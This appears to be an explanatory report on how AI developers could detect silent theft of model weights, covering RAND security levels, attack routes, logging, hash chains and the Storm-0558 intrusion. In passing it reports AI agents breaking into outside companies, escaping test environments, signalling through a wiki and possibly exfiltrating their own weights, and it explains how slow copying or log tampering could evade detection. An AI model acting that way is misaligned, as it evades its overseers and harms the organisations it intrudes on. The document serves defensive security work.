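# Detecting the theft of AI model weights when there is no public sign of it

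## Model weights and the ways they can be stolen

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training. A language model predicts the next word by turning text into numbers and putting them through a long series of multiplications and additions that use the weights. The weights and the code that does this arithmetic are enough to run the model. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models secret. Their customers send requests and receive replies without getting access to the weights.

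Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of data out of an organisation's systems. Because the weights are copied, the originals stay in place and still work. Some leaks become known because the files turn up online. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, counted one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, Meta's in 2023, and one arguable case, Mistral's in 2024. A silent leak is an exfiltration of weights with no public evidence, whether or not the developer knows about it.

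### What a thief gets

A model with 1.8 trillion weights, each stored in 16 bits (two bytes), takes up 3.6 terabytes, which fits on one portable hard drive. RAND put the leading models of 2024 in the terabyte range and expected them to grow. It thought their size helped defenders, because a large copy is easier to notice or block.

To run the copy, a thief needs computing power and the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together. Neither is much of an obstacle. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing would cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), whereas training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. The architecture is short enough for an engineer to memorize, and a thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights anyway.

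Whoever holds a model's weights can train them further, on any data and for any purpose. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can undo this by changing the weights. Developers also run filter programs, called classifiers, that are separate from the weights and that check requests and replies and block some of them. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 runs behind broader filters. A thief who copied those weights would have the model without the filters, and the developer could not monitor the thief's use or stop it by closing an account. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reported a similar weakness in models whose developers publish the weights.

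A July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gives some idea of the stakes. The institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models, with safeguards off and internet access on. According to the same commentary, a model acted against real targets on the internet in ten of the runs.

### Where the weights are and who can reach them

A training cluster, a large group of linked computers, produces a model's weights by adjusting them repeatedly. The engineers who run the training and the administrators of the machines can access the weights there, and increasingly AI agents can too. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an employee had set agents to work, outside the company's monitoring, on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The company found out because one of the agents deleted a large number of jobs.

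During training, the cluster saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights that let a run resume after a crash. Researchers load these checkpoints and the finished weights to test the model or train it further, so access also extends to research staff and to whoever manages the storage and its encryption keys. Each extra copy needs its own protection. RAND lists less secure additional copies as a separate attack route and advises developers to keep all copies on a small number of monitored systems.

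To serve users, the developer loads the weights onto inference servers, the computers that produce the model's replies. Customers reach these servers only through an interface that takes requests and returns text. Engineers who install software on the servers have deeper access, and so does an intruder who manages to run code there. A commercial service has to stay online, which limits how far the developer can isolate the servers.

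Much of this hardware belongs to a cloud company. Its technicians have physical access to the machines, and its administrators may control software that runs beneath the developer's own. Anthropic expects its exposure to grow as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies in maturity. A developer that owns its data centres has to secure them itself. In October 2026 Anthropic added the physical security of data centres to its published security goals because it was building more of its own.

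The last place the weights go is an outside host, an organisation that runs the model independently on its own premises. The host's administrators control the machines, and the developer sees only the machine records that the host agrees to share.

### RAND's routes and levels

RAND listed 38 ways someone could get at model weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and security staff at AI companies. They kept a method on the list if they found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public.

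| RAND's group | Routes | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Attacks through software flaws, known or unknown to the vendor |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Deceiving staff, cracking passwords, using exposed ones |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Flaws or deliberate back doors in login and encryption systems |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Configuration errors, less secure copies |
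| AI-specific routes | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software, distillation |
| Non-trivial access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps, signals leaking from equipment |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Anything from a planted device to a military takeover |
| Supply chain | 3 | Equipment, outside code, vendors with access |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, placing a candidate in a job |

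Distillation is the odd one out, since it means training a model on another model's replies and so copies abilities without taking the weights.

The experts largely agreed about the first four groups, which cover ordinary computer security. Their answers varied widely on wiretaps, break-ins, suppliers and human agents, and they disagreed more about what states can do than about what criminals can do. RAND rated eight routes as probably out of reach for everyone up to and including crime syndicates, but feasible for the strongest state operations. The experts disagreed little about insiders, whom they considered a significant risk.

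RAND used this material to define five security levels, each based on the attackers that a system at that level can probably stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs and untargeted mass attacks, and level 2 should stop most opportunistic attempts by professional hackers. Level 3 extends to crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. Level 4 covers most standard operations by leading state-backed groups, the kind that the top cyber powers can carry out more than a hundred times a year. Level 5 is for the top-priority operations of the most capable institutions. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 proposal for putting level 5 into practice, describes these institutions as having "expertise years ahead of the public state of the art".

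RAND wanted to give developers and policymakers a "shared language", and to a fair extent it has. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared companies' published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found weight security in 11 of them. Google DeepMind's February 2025 policy recommended protection at RAND levels 2 to 4, depending on what a model can do. RAND later extended the scheme to algorithmic insights, the know-how behind training, and listed 44 ways to obtain them.

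The levels also differ in how much evidence a theft would leave behind. At level 1, RAND calls for an access log showing who or what read, moved or decrypted the weights, and when. Level 2 adds logging of all sensitive interactions and tracking of copies across the network. Level 3 adds automated searches for unusual activity, decoys, and frequent compromise assessments, which are searches for signs of unreported intrusions. Level 4 builds output rate limits and log protection into the hardware. A developer well below level 3 may therefore have little evidence about whether its weights have been stolen. But a high level doesn't prove that nobody has stolen them, because a level is a judgement about which attackers would probably fail. RAND describes the benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

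### Where leading developers stand

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, attributes the finding to two people familiar with the matter and adds that Reuters could not verify it. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", a remark Mehta (2026) also reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. Another 2026 analysis, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, rated frontier companies slightly higher, broadly at level 3.

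Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The complaint is reasonable, since an outsider cannot tell from public documents whether a control works. But the company's own statements support RAND's assessments. Anthropic has applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard since the release of Claude Opus 4, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the company's 2026 policy commits it to keeping at least those protections for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The stated aim is to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic's August 2026 risk report leaves two kinds of attacker out of scope: sophisticated insiders, and states using chains of previously unknown software flaws. The company said that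 no frontier developer, including itself, meets that bar. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought this was plainly inadequate for the models Anthropic now has.

RAND's level 3 and Anthropic's ASL-3 differ in which insiders they cover, so a regulator who hears "level three" should ask which standard is meant and whom it excludes. RAND's level 3 covers insider threats, while ASL-3 excludes sophisticated ones, which Anthropic's policy has defined as insiders who have standing access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process weights. Read literally, this definition might include a cloud provider's technicians as well as Anthropic's own staff, and critics have disputed whether it should.

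The same risk report lists ten controls, including two-person approval for access to weights, central monitoring for anomalies, and limits on egress (data leaving a data centre or network). Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten and did not identify the six, so an outside reader cannot tell which controls have known gaps.

As of October 2026, the company's goals included substantially hardening its internal systems by July 1, 2027. It had also built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security to learn how much the security would reduce productivity. In May it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it planned to run some inference systems in isolated environments soon, though it had put little of its effort into physical security to match.

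### The traces each route could leave

For detecting a theft, sorting the routes by where the evidence would be is more useful than RAND's sorting by method.

An intruder on the network has to find the weights, read them and send them out. Each step, including the initial break-in, can leave evidence, such as a sign-in from an unfamiliar device, a program that does not belong on a server, an unexplained read of the weight files or a rise in outbound traffic. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about the company's technology. Messages are tiny compared with terabytes of weights, so that breach is little evidence of whether anyone would notice a theft of weights. An attacker who controls the access system may also be able to avoid or alter its log, and a wiretap may leave no entry in the log at all.

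Most of those signs are absent when the thief is an insider, because the credentials are valid, the device is familiar, and reading the weights may be part of the job. The remaining signs are unusual patterns of access, such as reading the weights without a task that explains it, accessing them at an odd hour, or copying them to a place where nobody needs a copy. Some evidence may lie outside the computers, such as an approach by a foreign agent or a job applicant's false history. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that AI labs have been recruiting from US intelligence for this purpose.

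Physical theft can avoid the network, in which case measuring outbound traffic won't detect it. The evidence is instead in door records, camera footage, equipment inventories and the server's record of a newly attached device. A device that someone attaches for an hour and then removes is much harder to spot than a missing drive or an armed break-in.

If thieves get in through a supplier, the traces may be in the supplier's logs, which the developer might never see. Anthropic had a milder incident involving suppliers in 2026. Contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. For roughly two weeks, they could access Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable models. Nobody took weights, but Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor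 chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning of it.

A model could also copy its own weights out of its developer's systems. Anthropic treats this as a risk pathway in its report on Mythos Preview. The traces might look like an insider's, because the model would be using access that its developer had given it.

Any procedure that looks for such traces can fail in two ways. It can raise a false alarm, as the gates at the door of a clothes shop do when a customer has paid but the cashier forgot to remove the tag. It can also miss a theft, as the gates do when a thief leaves with a coat whose tag came off in the fitting room. A detector's false-alarm rate is the chance that it raises an alarm when there is no theft, and its miss rate is the chance that it raises no alarm during one. Making the gates more sensitive generally means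 fewer misses and more false alarms, though no setting will catch the coat without a tag. An insider whose theft looks like ordinary work is similarly hard to detect, and a rule strict enough to flag that person would also flag colleagues who are doing their jobs.

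## Why a theft can go unnoticed

A developer whose model weights have been stolen may announce the theft, know about it and keep quiet, or not know about it. In the last two cases the developer publishes nothing, so outsiders cannot tell these cases from each other or from one in which no theft occurred. Whether the developer knows matters to a regulator, because a duty to report thefts can only reveal those the developer knows about, and someone has to detect the others first.

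A company can know about an intrusion and not disclose it. The public learned of the 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's messaging system in 2024, from press reports including Woollacott's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. The New York Times, which broke the story, reported that OpenAI's executives had told their staff and board in April 2023, but not the public or the police. The executives reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer data and was probably a private individual without ties to a foreign government. They may well have been right, but nobody outside the company could check for more than a year. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, OpenAI also kept quiet for weeks in 2026 after its AI agents had used the site as a message board.

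In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets, without OpenAI's knowledge. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On July 20 OpenAI found evidence that the intruder was its own agents, and it said so publicly a day later. For about a week, OpenAI had been silent because it didn't know, and an outsider could not have distinguished this from its silence in 2023.

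### Why the developer may miss it

A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so the developer can detect the theft only by noticing the copying or what the thief does with the copy. If the thief uses the copy in private, the developer can detect only the copying.

A developer's own machines routinely copy the weights for every checkpoint and every inference server. Suppose a developer loads one copy of a 3.6-terabyte model onto each of 500 groups of servers. That update moves 1.8 petabytes (1.8 million gigabytes) inside the data centre, and a thief's copy would add 0.2%. Traffic leaving the data centre is a better place to look, because few legitimate tasks require the weights to leave.

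Investigators who suspect a theft check the access log, but it may not go back far enough. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. The *M-Trends 2026 Report*, from the Google-owned security company Mandiant, contrasts that habit with a campaign in which intruders stayed hidden for 393 days on average. Someone who discovers such an intrusion on day 393 has no log entries for the first 303 days. The lost entries would show how the intruder got in and, as Kutscher (2026) points out in *M-Trends 2026*, may also show what the intruder read. Microsoft ran into this problem in 2023, when it had no logs to show how hackers had obtained one of its signing keys.

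The campaign takes its name from BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that gives an intruder lasting access. Google attributes the campaign to suspected Chinese hackers, and its targets make it more relevant to AI developers than most espionage. Bloomberg Government's *'Most Prevalent' Chinese Hackers Target Tech, Law Firms* (2025) reported that the hackers were after US technology companies and law firms. The news site CyberScoop reported that their goals included stealing intellectual property, and that the researchers who uncovered the campaign did not know how far it extended. Larsen, who worked on the research at Google, explains the long stays in *BRICKSTORM* partly by where the intruders put the program. They chose network equipment and the software that runs virtual machines, which often lack the monitoring tools that companies install on ordinary computers, and keeping logs for longer does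 not help if a machine never recorded useful ones.

Intruders can also tamper with the records that do exist. Mandiant has seen them clear system logs and disguise changes to files. The security firm Sygnia discovered an operation by Velvet Ant, a group linked to China. According to Clubic's *Un groupe lié à la Chine accusé d'avoir espionné un réseau* (2026), the group replaced the login components of Linux machines with rigged versions and collected the credentials that people typed in. It had been inside the isolated network of a large organisation since 2016. Login records from such machines depend on software that the intruder installed, so investigators can't safely rely on them.

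Sometimes the evidence exists but nobody has looked at it. After OpenAI's announcement in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed its models' behaviour and found that Claude had got into the systems of three companies (Zimmermann, 2026, *Claude AI escapes isolated test environment, infiltrates three companies*). OpenAI conceded that early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) added that the agents had also broken into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. A research environment may be less closely watched than the place where a company keeps its best weights, so these incidents don't prove that a theft of weights would also have gone unnoticed. They do mean that a developer who says it has logs offers little assurance unless it can also say who reads them and how soon.

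### Why the thief and the developer keep quiet

A state that steals a model can use it for hacking, intelligence analysis or research without anyone else knowing. Publishing the weights would give them to the state's rivals. It would also let the developer confirm the theft by comparing the files with its own, and start investigating how the thief got in. Selling the weights carries much the same risk, since a buyer can leak them.

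Access to a developer's systems may be worth more to a state than the model it steals. Jeffrey Ladish, who once worked on Anthropic's security team and now runs the research group Palisade, said in a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, that a previously unknown software flaw can cost millions of dollars to find. Each use of the flaw, he said, gives defenders a chance to notice and repair it. A state that already has access therefore has a reason to keep it secret and return for the next model.

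Ladish also described how China stole plans for the F-35, an American fighter jet, and later built a similar aircraft. Outsiders could see that aircraft and compare it with the original, but they can't do the same with a model that runs on a government's own servers.

Criminals have different incentives, because anyone who wants a ransom has to tell the victim. In 44% of Mandiant's 2025 ransomware cases, the victim first learned of the attack from the attackers. A blackmailed developer would therefore know about the theft, but might pay to keep it secret from the public.

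A developer that discloses a theft can lose customers, investors and staff time, and it may face stricter regulation. Brundage writes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that if a company gets hacked and the public never finds out, users and national security may suffer while the company faces no direct consequences. Where the law doesn't require a report, the company decides whether to make one. It may also have legitimate reasons to wait, since an early announcement can warn an intruder whom investigators are still watching.

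Poor logs make it more tempting to stay quiet about a break-in. Mandiant warns that a company that cannot establish what an intruder took may have to assume the worst and disclose that. For an AI developer, the worst would be the theft of its leading model. Good logs might have let it report the break-in and show that the weights were safe, but without them it has to choose between making an alarming announcement and saying nothing. A company that hardly looks can also truthfully say that it has seen no evidence of theft, so a regulator should ask what the company would have seen if a theft had happened.

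### How long intruders stay hidden

Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and discovery. In the attacks that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had taken remote IT jobs under false pretences. Those workers were insiders, and their employers had given them credentials. The 393 days for BRICKSTORM are an average, which a few very long stays can raise, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the medians.

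Mandiant also recorded how victims first learned of an intrusion:

| How the victim learned | All cases, 2024 | All cases, 2025 | Ransomware, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own staff or systems | 43% | 52% | 41% |
| An outside organisation | 43% | 34% | 15% |
| The attackers | 14% | 14% | 44% |

A thief who wants to keep a model for private use won't announce the theft with a ransom demand. Excluding cases that attackers announced, victims in 2025 discovered about 60% of attacks themselves and learned of the other 40% from outsiders. Outsiders need evidence to notice a theft. They might find stolen files for sale, or trace an attack on one company to servers that the same intruder used against another. If the thief keeps the model private, there is little such evidence for them to find.

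These figures cover only intrusions that someone eventually found. Nobody knows what proportion of espionage cases are never found, but if it is one in three, the true median is the time it took investigators to find three quarters of the cases they did find, which is longer than 122 days and could be much longer. The improvement from 43% to 52% has the same weakness, because a company that gets better at catching clumsy intruders will raise its percentage without catching any more of the careful ones.

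Mandiant's figures are also not specific to AI developers. Its cases come from more than 16 industries, and although high technology was the most frequent target, at 17%, that category includes many companies that have never trained a model. A leading developer probably has better monitoring than most of them, but it is also a more attractive target, and the attackers it worries about most are the ones with the longest dwell times. It's hard to say whether the better monitoring outweighs the greater threat.

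Dwell time also measures the wrong interval, because the developer needs to detect the intruder before the copy is finished. An intruder who copies the weights on the second day and is caught on the fourteenth has a short dwell time but still has the complete model. Conversely, a long stay doesn't prove that anyone took anything large. *Bulgaria Discovers Massive Government Breach After Five Years of Undetected Spying* (Paganini, 2026) reports that intruders took 130 gigabytes of government files over five years. That averages about 70 megabytes a day, and at that rate a 3.6-terabyte model would take almost 140 years to copy. A few government files can be useful on their own, but a thief needs nearly all of a model's weights. The Bulgarian case is therefore good evidence that an intruder can remain inside for years, but it gives little evidence that a bulk copy would escape notice.

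### Why the famous leaks are misleading

Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and anyone could download them. The post made the leak public, so nobody needed a detector to find it. Mistral's leaked model also came to light when a copy appeared online.

These two cases are famous because the files were public, so they don't show that stolen weights tend to end up on the internet. If someone with access to LLaMA had passed the weights to an intelligence service instead, the weights would still have been stolen, but there would have been no news story. A list of known leaks therefore consists mostly or entirely of leaks by people who wanted an audience. The number of leaks the public hears about each year doesn't show how often weights are stolen either, because it depends on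 what thieves do with them afterwards.

Ladish compared leaked lists of the US National Security Agency's (NSA) targets with public disclosures and found that most of the targets never appeared in them. He concluded that victims never detect most attacks by states. The comparison is good evidence that state hacking seldom becomes public. It is weaker evidence about detection, because some targets may have found the intruder and kept quiet, and the NSA may have failed to break into others.

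A year without a reported theft should reassure a regulator less if thefts are unlikely to become public. Suppose, as an invented example, that she starts with a 20% chance that a state stole a particular model during the year, and thinks that four out of five such thefts would stay out of the news. In 100 such years, there would be 20 with a theft, 16 of them unreported, and 80 without one. So 16 of the 96 years without news would include a theft, and her estimate should fall from 20% to about 17%. If she thought half of such thefts would become public, it should fall to about 11%.

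### Who noticed the recent break-ins

In April 2026 a small group of outsiders got access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. The group, which gathers information about unreleased models on a private Discord channel, kept using the model and demonstrated it live to Bloomberg. The Next Web reported that Anthropic was investigating the claims after Bloomberg's article of April 21. According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group also used information that other hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup. This was probably the supplier incident described earlier, since both accounts involve contractors, a vendor and a report from outside the company.

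The group wanted people to know, which probably made it lose access sooner. It also used the model on servers that Anthropic could monitor, where each request could leave a record. Someone with a private copy of the weights would not have sought attention or needed those servers.

*The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) recounts how researchers at Hacktron AI, a small security firm, took control of two OpenAI employee accounts in July 2026. They reached the company's private code with the help of Anthropic's Claude. *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (International Business Times, 2026) described the attack as part of security testing. Unlike testers, spies would not report what they found. The test showed that a small firm could get well inside OpenAI, but private code is not the same as weights, and the test doesn't establish that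 the researchers could have gone on to copy a model.

The US government's main public warning about copying concerned distillation rather than the theft of weights. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, said AI companies based in China were using distillation on leading American models. Distillation is easier to notice than a theft of weights because the copier has to send requests, often a great many, through the developer's own service. But it also complicates the search for stolen weights, because it is another possible reason for a rival's model to suddenly start resembling a developer's own. The resemblance alone doesn't prove either distillation or theft.

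In the Mythos case, outsiders knew before the developer did, and the same was true of OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face. Anthropic searched for and found its own models' break-ins, but only after another company's trouble gave it a reason to look. These cases call for the same caution as the famous leaks. They may understate how often developers catch intrusions themselves, because journalists are unlikely to hear about an intrusion that a developer catches early and ends quietly.

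### Whether undetected theft is likely, and whether it matters

Some people think that theft by a strong state is nearly inevitable. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, calls them "security doomers" but accepts much of their argument. He agrees that attackers need to succeed only once and have enormous resources. Stuxnet, the computer attack on Iran's uranium enrichment, reportedly cost about a billion dollars. He also agrees that a company that drastically tightened security on its own would fall behind its competitors.

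Brundage nevertheless thinks weights are a good candidate for protection, because they are large and almost nobody needs direct access to them, including most of the researchers who work with the models. Engineers could limit what passes through a data centre's cables and how fast, and require several people to approve any transfer of the weights. He points out that organisations already protect the private keys behind secure web traffic, though people everywhere rely on these keys daily and some would be worth billions of dollars to a thief.

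Brundage's argument that silent theft is preventable is sound, but it is less useful for judging whether one has already happened, because he was describing security that companies could build. He expected their actual security to fall short against the most sophisticated states, and the assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic that Faisal reported suggest that it still does. In 2024, Ladish guessed that most developers were between RAND's security levels 2 and 3.

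A vulnerable company has not necessarily been robbed. Ladish thinks that the best state hackers can get into almost any target, but that each attack takes enough resources that they have to choose between targets. He expects leading AI companies to be among their top choices. That seems reasonable, but it is a judgement about motives, and nobody has the data to turn it into a probability.

Some also doubt that the theft would matter. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was widely said to have matched OpenAI's o1 model for a few million dollars, and if imitation is that cheap, there is little reason to steal. Brundage replied that the real cost was far higher and that DeepSeek's model still trailed OpenAI's best on various tests. He also expected that some of those who want other developers' work would need the original weights, because distillation would not give them enough. The agencies' 2026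 warning can support either side, since it confirms both that foreign developers want what American models can do and that they can get some of it without breaking in.

Weights also lose value as better models come out. Brundage, writing soon after the release of GPT-4.5, judged that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main area of competition. If so, a stolen model gives a commercial rival a lead of months at most. By the time an investigator uncovers an intrusion that began 393 days earlier, the model may have little commercial value.

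A thief can do a lot in those months, and some dangers do not fade when the model falls behind. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, it can still do so after its successor comes out. Its safeguards won't prevent this, because a thief who has the weights can remove them. Ladish's group removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. Harjas worries that a state could steal a model that does AI research better than people, use it to build the next model, and perhaps erase the American lead. The state would also need a great deal of computing power, which it might not have.

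A stolen model's age is a better reason to stop worrying about commercial rivals than about weapons. Fast detection also matters, because an alarm on the first day may stop the copying, but the developer cannot get the copy back a year later. Even a late alarm has some use, since an intruder who took last year's model may still have access when the developer finishes training the next one.

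## Recording every access to the weights

A developer that records every use of its weights can look for uses that nobody can explain. It first lists every copy of the weights and encrypts them so that each use requires a key. It then logs every key release, read and transfer, and sends the log to a system that the people and machines being logged cannot alter. Finally, it compares the log with measurements from independent equipment.

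### From the list of copies to the log

The list has to cover checkpoints, backups and compressed versions as well as the copies on inference servers and outside hosts' machines. It gives each copy's location, the person responsible for it, its encryption key and its deletion date. Compressed versions are easy to overlook because engineers routinely make them to save memory. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight but 0.5 terabytes at 4 bits, and a program that looks for exact duplicates of the original file won't find the smaller one. So the developer also needs to search its storage for large files that aren't on the list. It probably won't encrypt a copy it has missed or log access to it, so a thief could read that copy without leaving a log entry.

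Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key, a short secret number, can read it. The developer encrypts each copy of the weights with its own key and keeps the keys in a separate service, ideally on hardware that resists tampering. When a server needs to load the model, it requests the key from this service, which checks which machine sent the request, what software the machine is running and whether anyone has approved the load. The service then releases the key and logs the release. Because every legitimate load has to go through this service, the developer can count loads that would otherwise be hard to pick out among billions of file operations.

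A thief can still get around the key service by stealing a key. A typical key is 32 bytes long, far too small for a limit on outgoing data to block. The thief then needs only the encrypted file, which the developer may guard less closely because it is encrypted. An intruder who controls an inference server doesn't need the key. The server must decrypt the weights to use them, so the intruder can copy them from its memory without causing another key release.

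Each log entry should give the time, the person, the machine, the copy of the weights, the amount of data, the purpose and the people who approved the request. The purpose and the approval matter most for catching insiders, whose access otherwise looks normal. If an AI agent makes the request, the entry should also name the person who started the agent. Nobody can carefully review every load of the weights when hundreds of groups of servers restart regularly. Two people can instead approve a deployment once, for named machines and a fixed number of loads, and the key service can refuse any request beyond those limits.

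The machines send their entries to the separate log system as events happen. They can add entries but not delete them, and the log system's administrators have no access to the weights. An intruder who takes over an inference server can stop it from sending new entries but can't erase the old ones. If each machine also has to send a short signal every minute, even when it has nothing to report, the log system can raise an alarm when the signals stop.

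### How a log can reveal tampering

The log system's own administrators, or an intruder who gains access to it, could change an entry. Cryptography can make the change visible, but it can't prevent it.

It does so with a hash function, a calculation that turns data of any length into a short number, the hash, which is usually 32 bytes long. The same data always gives the same hash, and the slightest change gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. In a hash chain, the log system calculates a hash for each new entry from the entry itself and the previous hash:

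$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, \text{entry}_i)$$

Here H is the hash function and h_i is the hash for entry number i. Suppose an administrator changes entry 500 of 10,000 to hide a key release. The hash for entry 500 changes, so the stored hashes for entry 501 and every later entry no longer match. The administrator could recalculate all 9,501 hashes from entry 500 onwards to make the chain consistent again. But the final hash would then differ from the original, which would expose the change if someone beyond the administrator's reach already held the original final hash. A developer could send its latest hash, which is only 32 bytes and doesn't reveal the entries, to an outside party every hour. The administrator could then avoid detection only when rewriting entries made since the last hourly hash.

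To check one old entry in a chain, an auditor needs every later entry. A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. The log system hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and keeps pairing until only one hash, the root, remains. With eight entries, an auditor who holds the root and wants to check entry 3 needs three other hashes: the one for entry 4, the one for the pair 1 and 2, and the one for the group 5 to 8. The auditor uses them to recalculate the root from entry 3 and sees whether it matches. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the check. Thirty doublings allow for about 1.07 billion entries, so 30 hashes, or 960 bytes, are enough to prove that an entry is among a billion without showing the auditor any of the others.

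Both methods prove only that nobody has changed the recorded entries, not that the system recorded everything or that the entries were true when they arrived. A hash chain could have exposed the intruders whom Mandiant saw clearing logs, if someone outside held a recent hash. It would not have helped with the equipment in the BRICKSTORM campaign that kept no useful logs. When Velvet Ant's hackers signed in with credentials they had collected, a hash chain would have preserved valid entries under the names of innocent employees.

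### Comparing the log with independent meters

To find gaps in the log, the developer can compare it with measurements from equipment that tracks the same activity in another way. For example, storage systems can count how much data they read, whether or not anyone asked for a key.

For example, a developer's log might show 400 approved loads of a 2-terabyte model in one day, which should add up to 800 terabytes read from storage. If the storage system's meter shows 806, the extra 6 terabytes equal three full copies of the model. That could mean three thefts, but the gap also has several innocent explanations.

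| Explanation | How it produces 6 extra terabytes | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Restarted loads | Six loads fail halfway and start again | Error messages from the six servers |
| Integrity checks | The storage system reads three copies to look for damage | Maintenance schedule |
| Backups | Engineers make three backups | Three new copies on the inventory |
| Meter error | The meter reads 0.75% too high | Test with a known amount of data |

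The gap is an exact multiple of the model's size, but this is weak evidence of theft because backups and integrity checks also read whole copies. The developer has to look for the records that each explanation would produce. If it finds error messages for four half-finished loads, those loads explain 4 terabytes of the gap, but the other 2 are still enough for one full copy of the model to have been stolen.

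A gap of zero doesn't prove that nothing was stolen, either. Suppose three of the 400 servers got the weights from neighbouring servers instead of from storage. The meter should then show 794 terabytes, and three stolen copies would bring it back to 800. To calculate the expected total, the developer therefore needs to know where each server got its copy.

Comparisons that cover less data are more sensitive. Three extra copies are 0.75% of the day's total, a difference that a slightly inaccurate meter could produce. But if one server with approval for a single load read all three, its meter would show 8 terabytes instead of 2, which is more than any plausible meter error. It makes sense to compare the log and the meters for each machine and each hour, and to use the total only as an extra check.

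Theft is harder to detect when the thief copies the weights slowly. Suppose that, after the developer has explained everything it can, the daily gap still varies at random, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) of 0.1 terabytes. A thief who copies all 2 terabytes in one day creates a gap 20 times that size. At 20 gigabytes a day, the theft takes 100 days and adds too little to any one day's gap to stand out. The developer can add up the daily gaps, but the standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of the number of days, reaching 1 terabyte after 100 days. The stolen 2 terabytes are then only twice the standard deviation, and an alarm set at that level would go off by chance in about 2% of 100-day periods.

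A storage meter cannot detect a copy that a thief makes from an inference server's memory after an approved load, because the server reads the same 2 terabytes from storage either way. The developer would also have to measure the data leaving the server.

### Storm-0558: the customer had a log and Microsoft did not

In May 2023, hackers began reading email on Microsoft's servers using a stolen Microsoft key. The most detailed public account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), written by a panel of US government and industry experts. The hackers, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and investigators link to China, got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

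Microsoft used the stolen key to sign tokens, small pieces of data that a mail server accepts as proof that a user has logged in. With the key, the hackers could make their own tokens. Microsoft had issued the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but it still worked two years later. It was supposed to work only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open company and government accounts too.

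The State Department noticed the intrusion on June 15, about a month after it began. Its premium licence included a log of every access to its mailboxes. Its analysts had recorded which programs normally read the mail and had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that raised an alarm when something else did. The activity that triggered the rule on June 16 could have been normal, and the rule had raised false alarms before, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

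The log worked partly because the hackers couldn't avoid it. CISA imitated their method of downloading mail and concluded that it always produced log entries. A key service for model weights should likewise ensure that nobody can decrypt a copy without leaving a record. The State Department's analysts also had three years of experience with unusual mailbox access, and the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations examined this log in detail.

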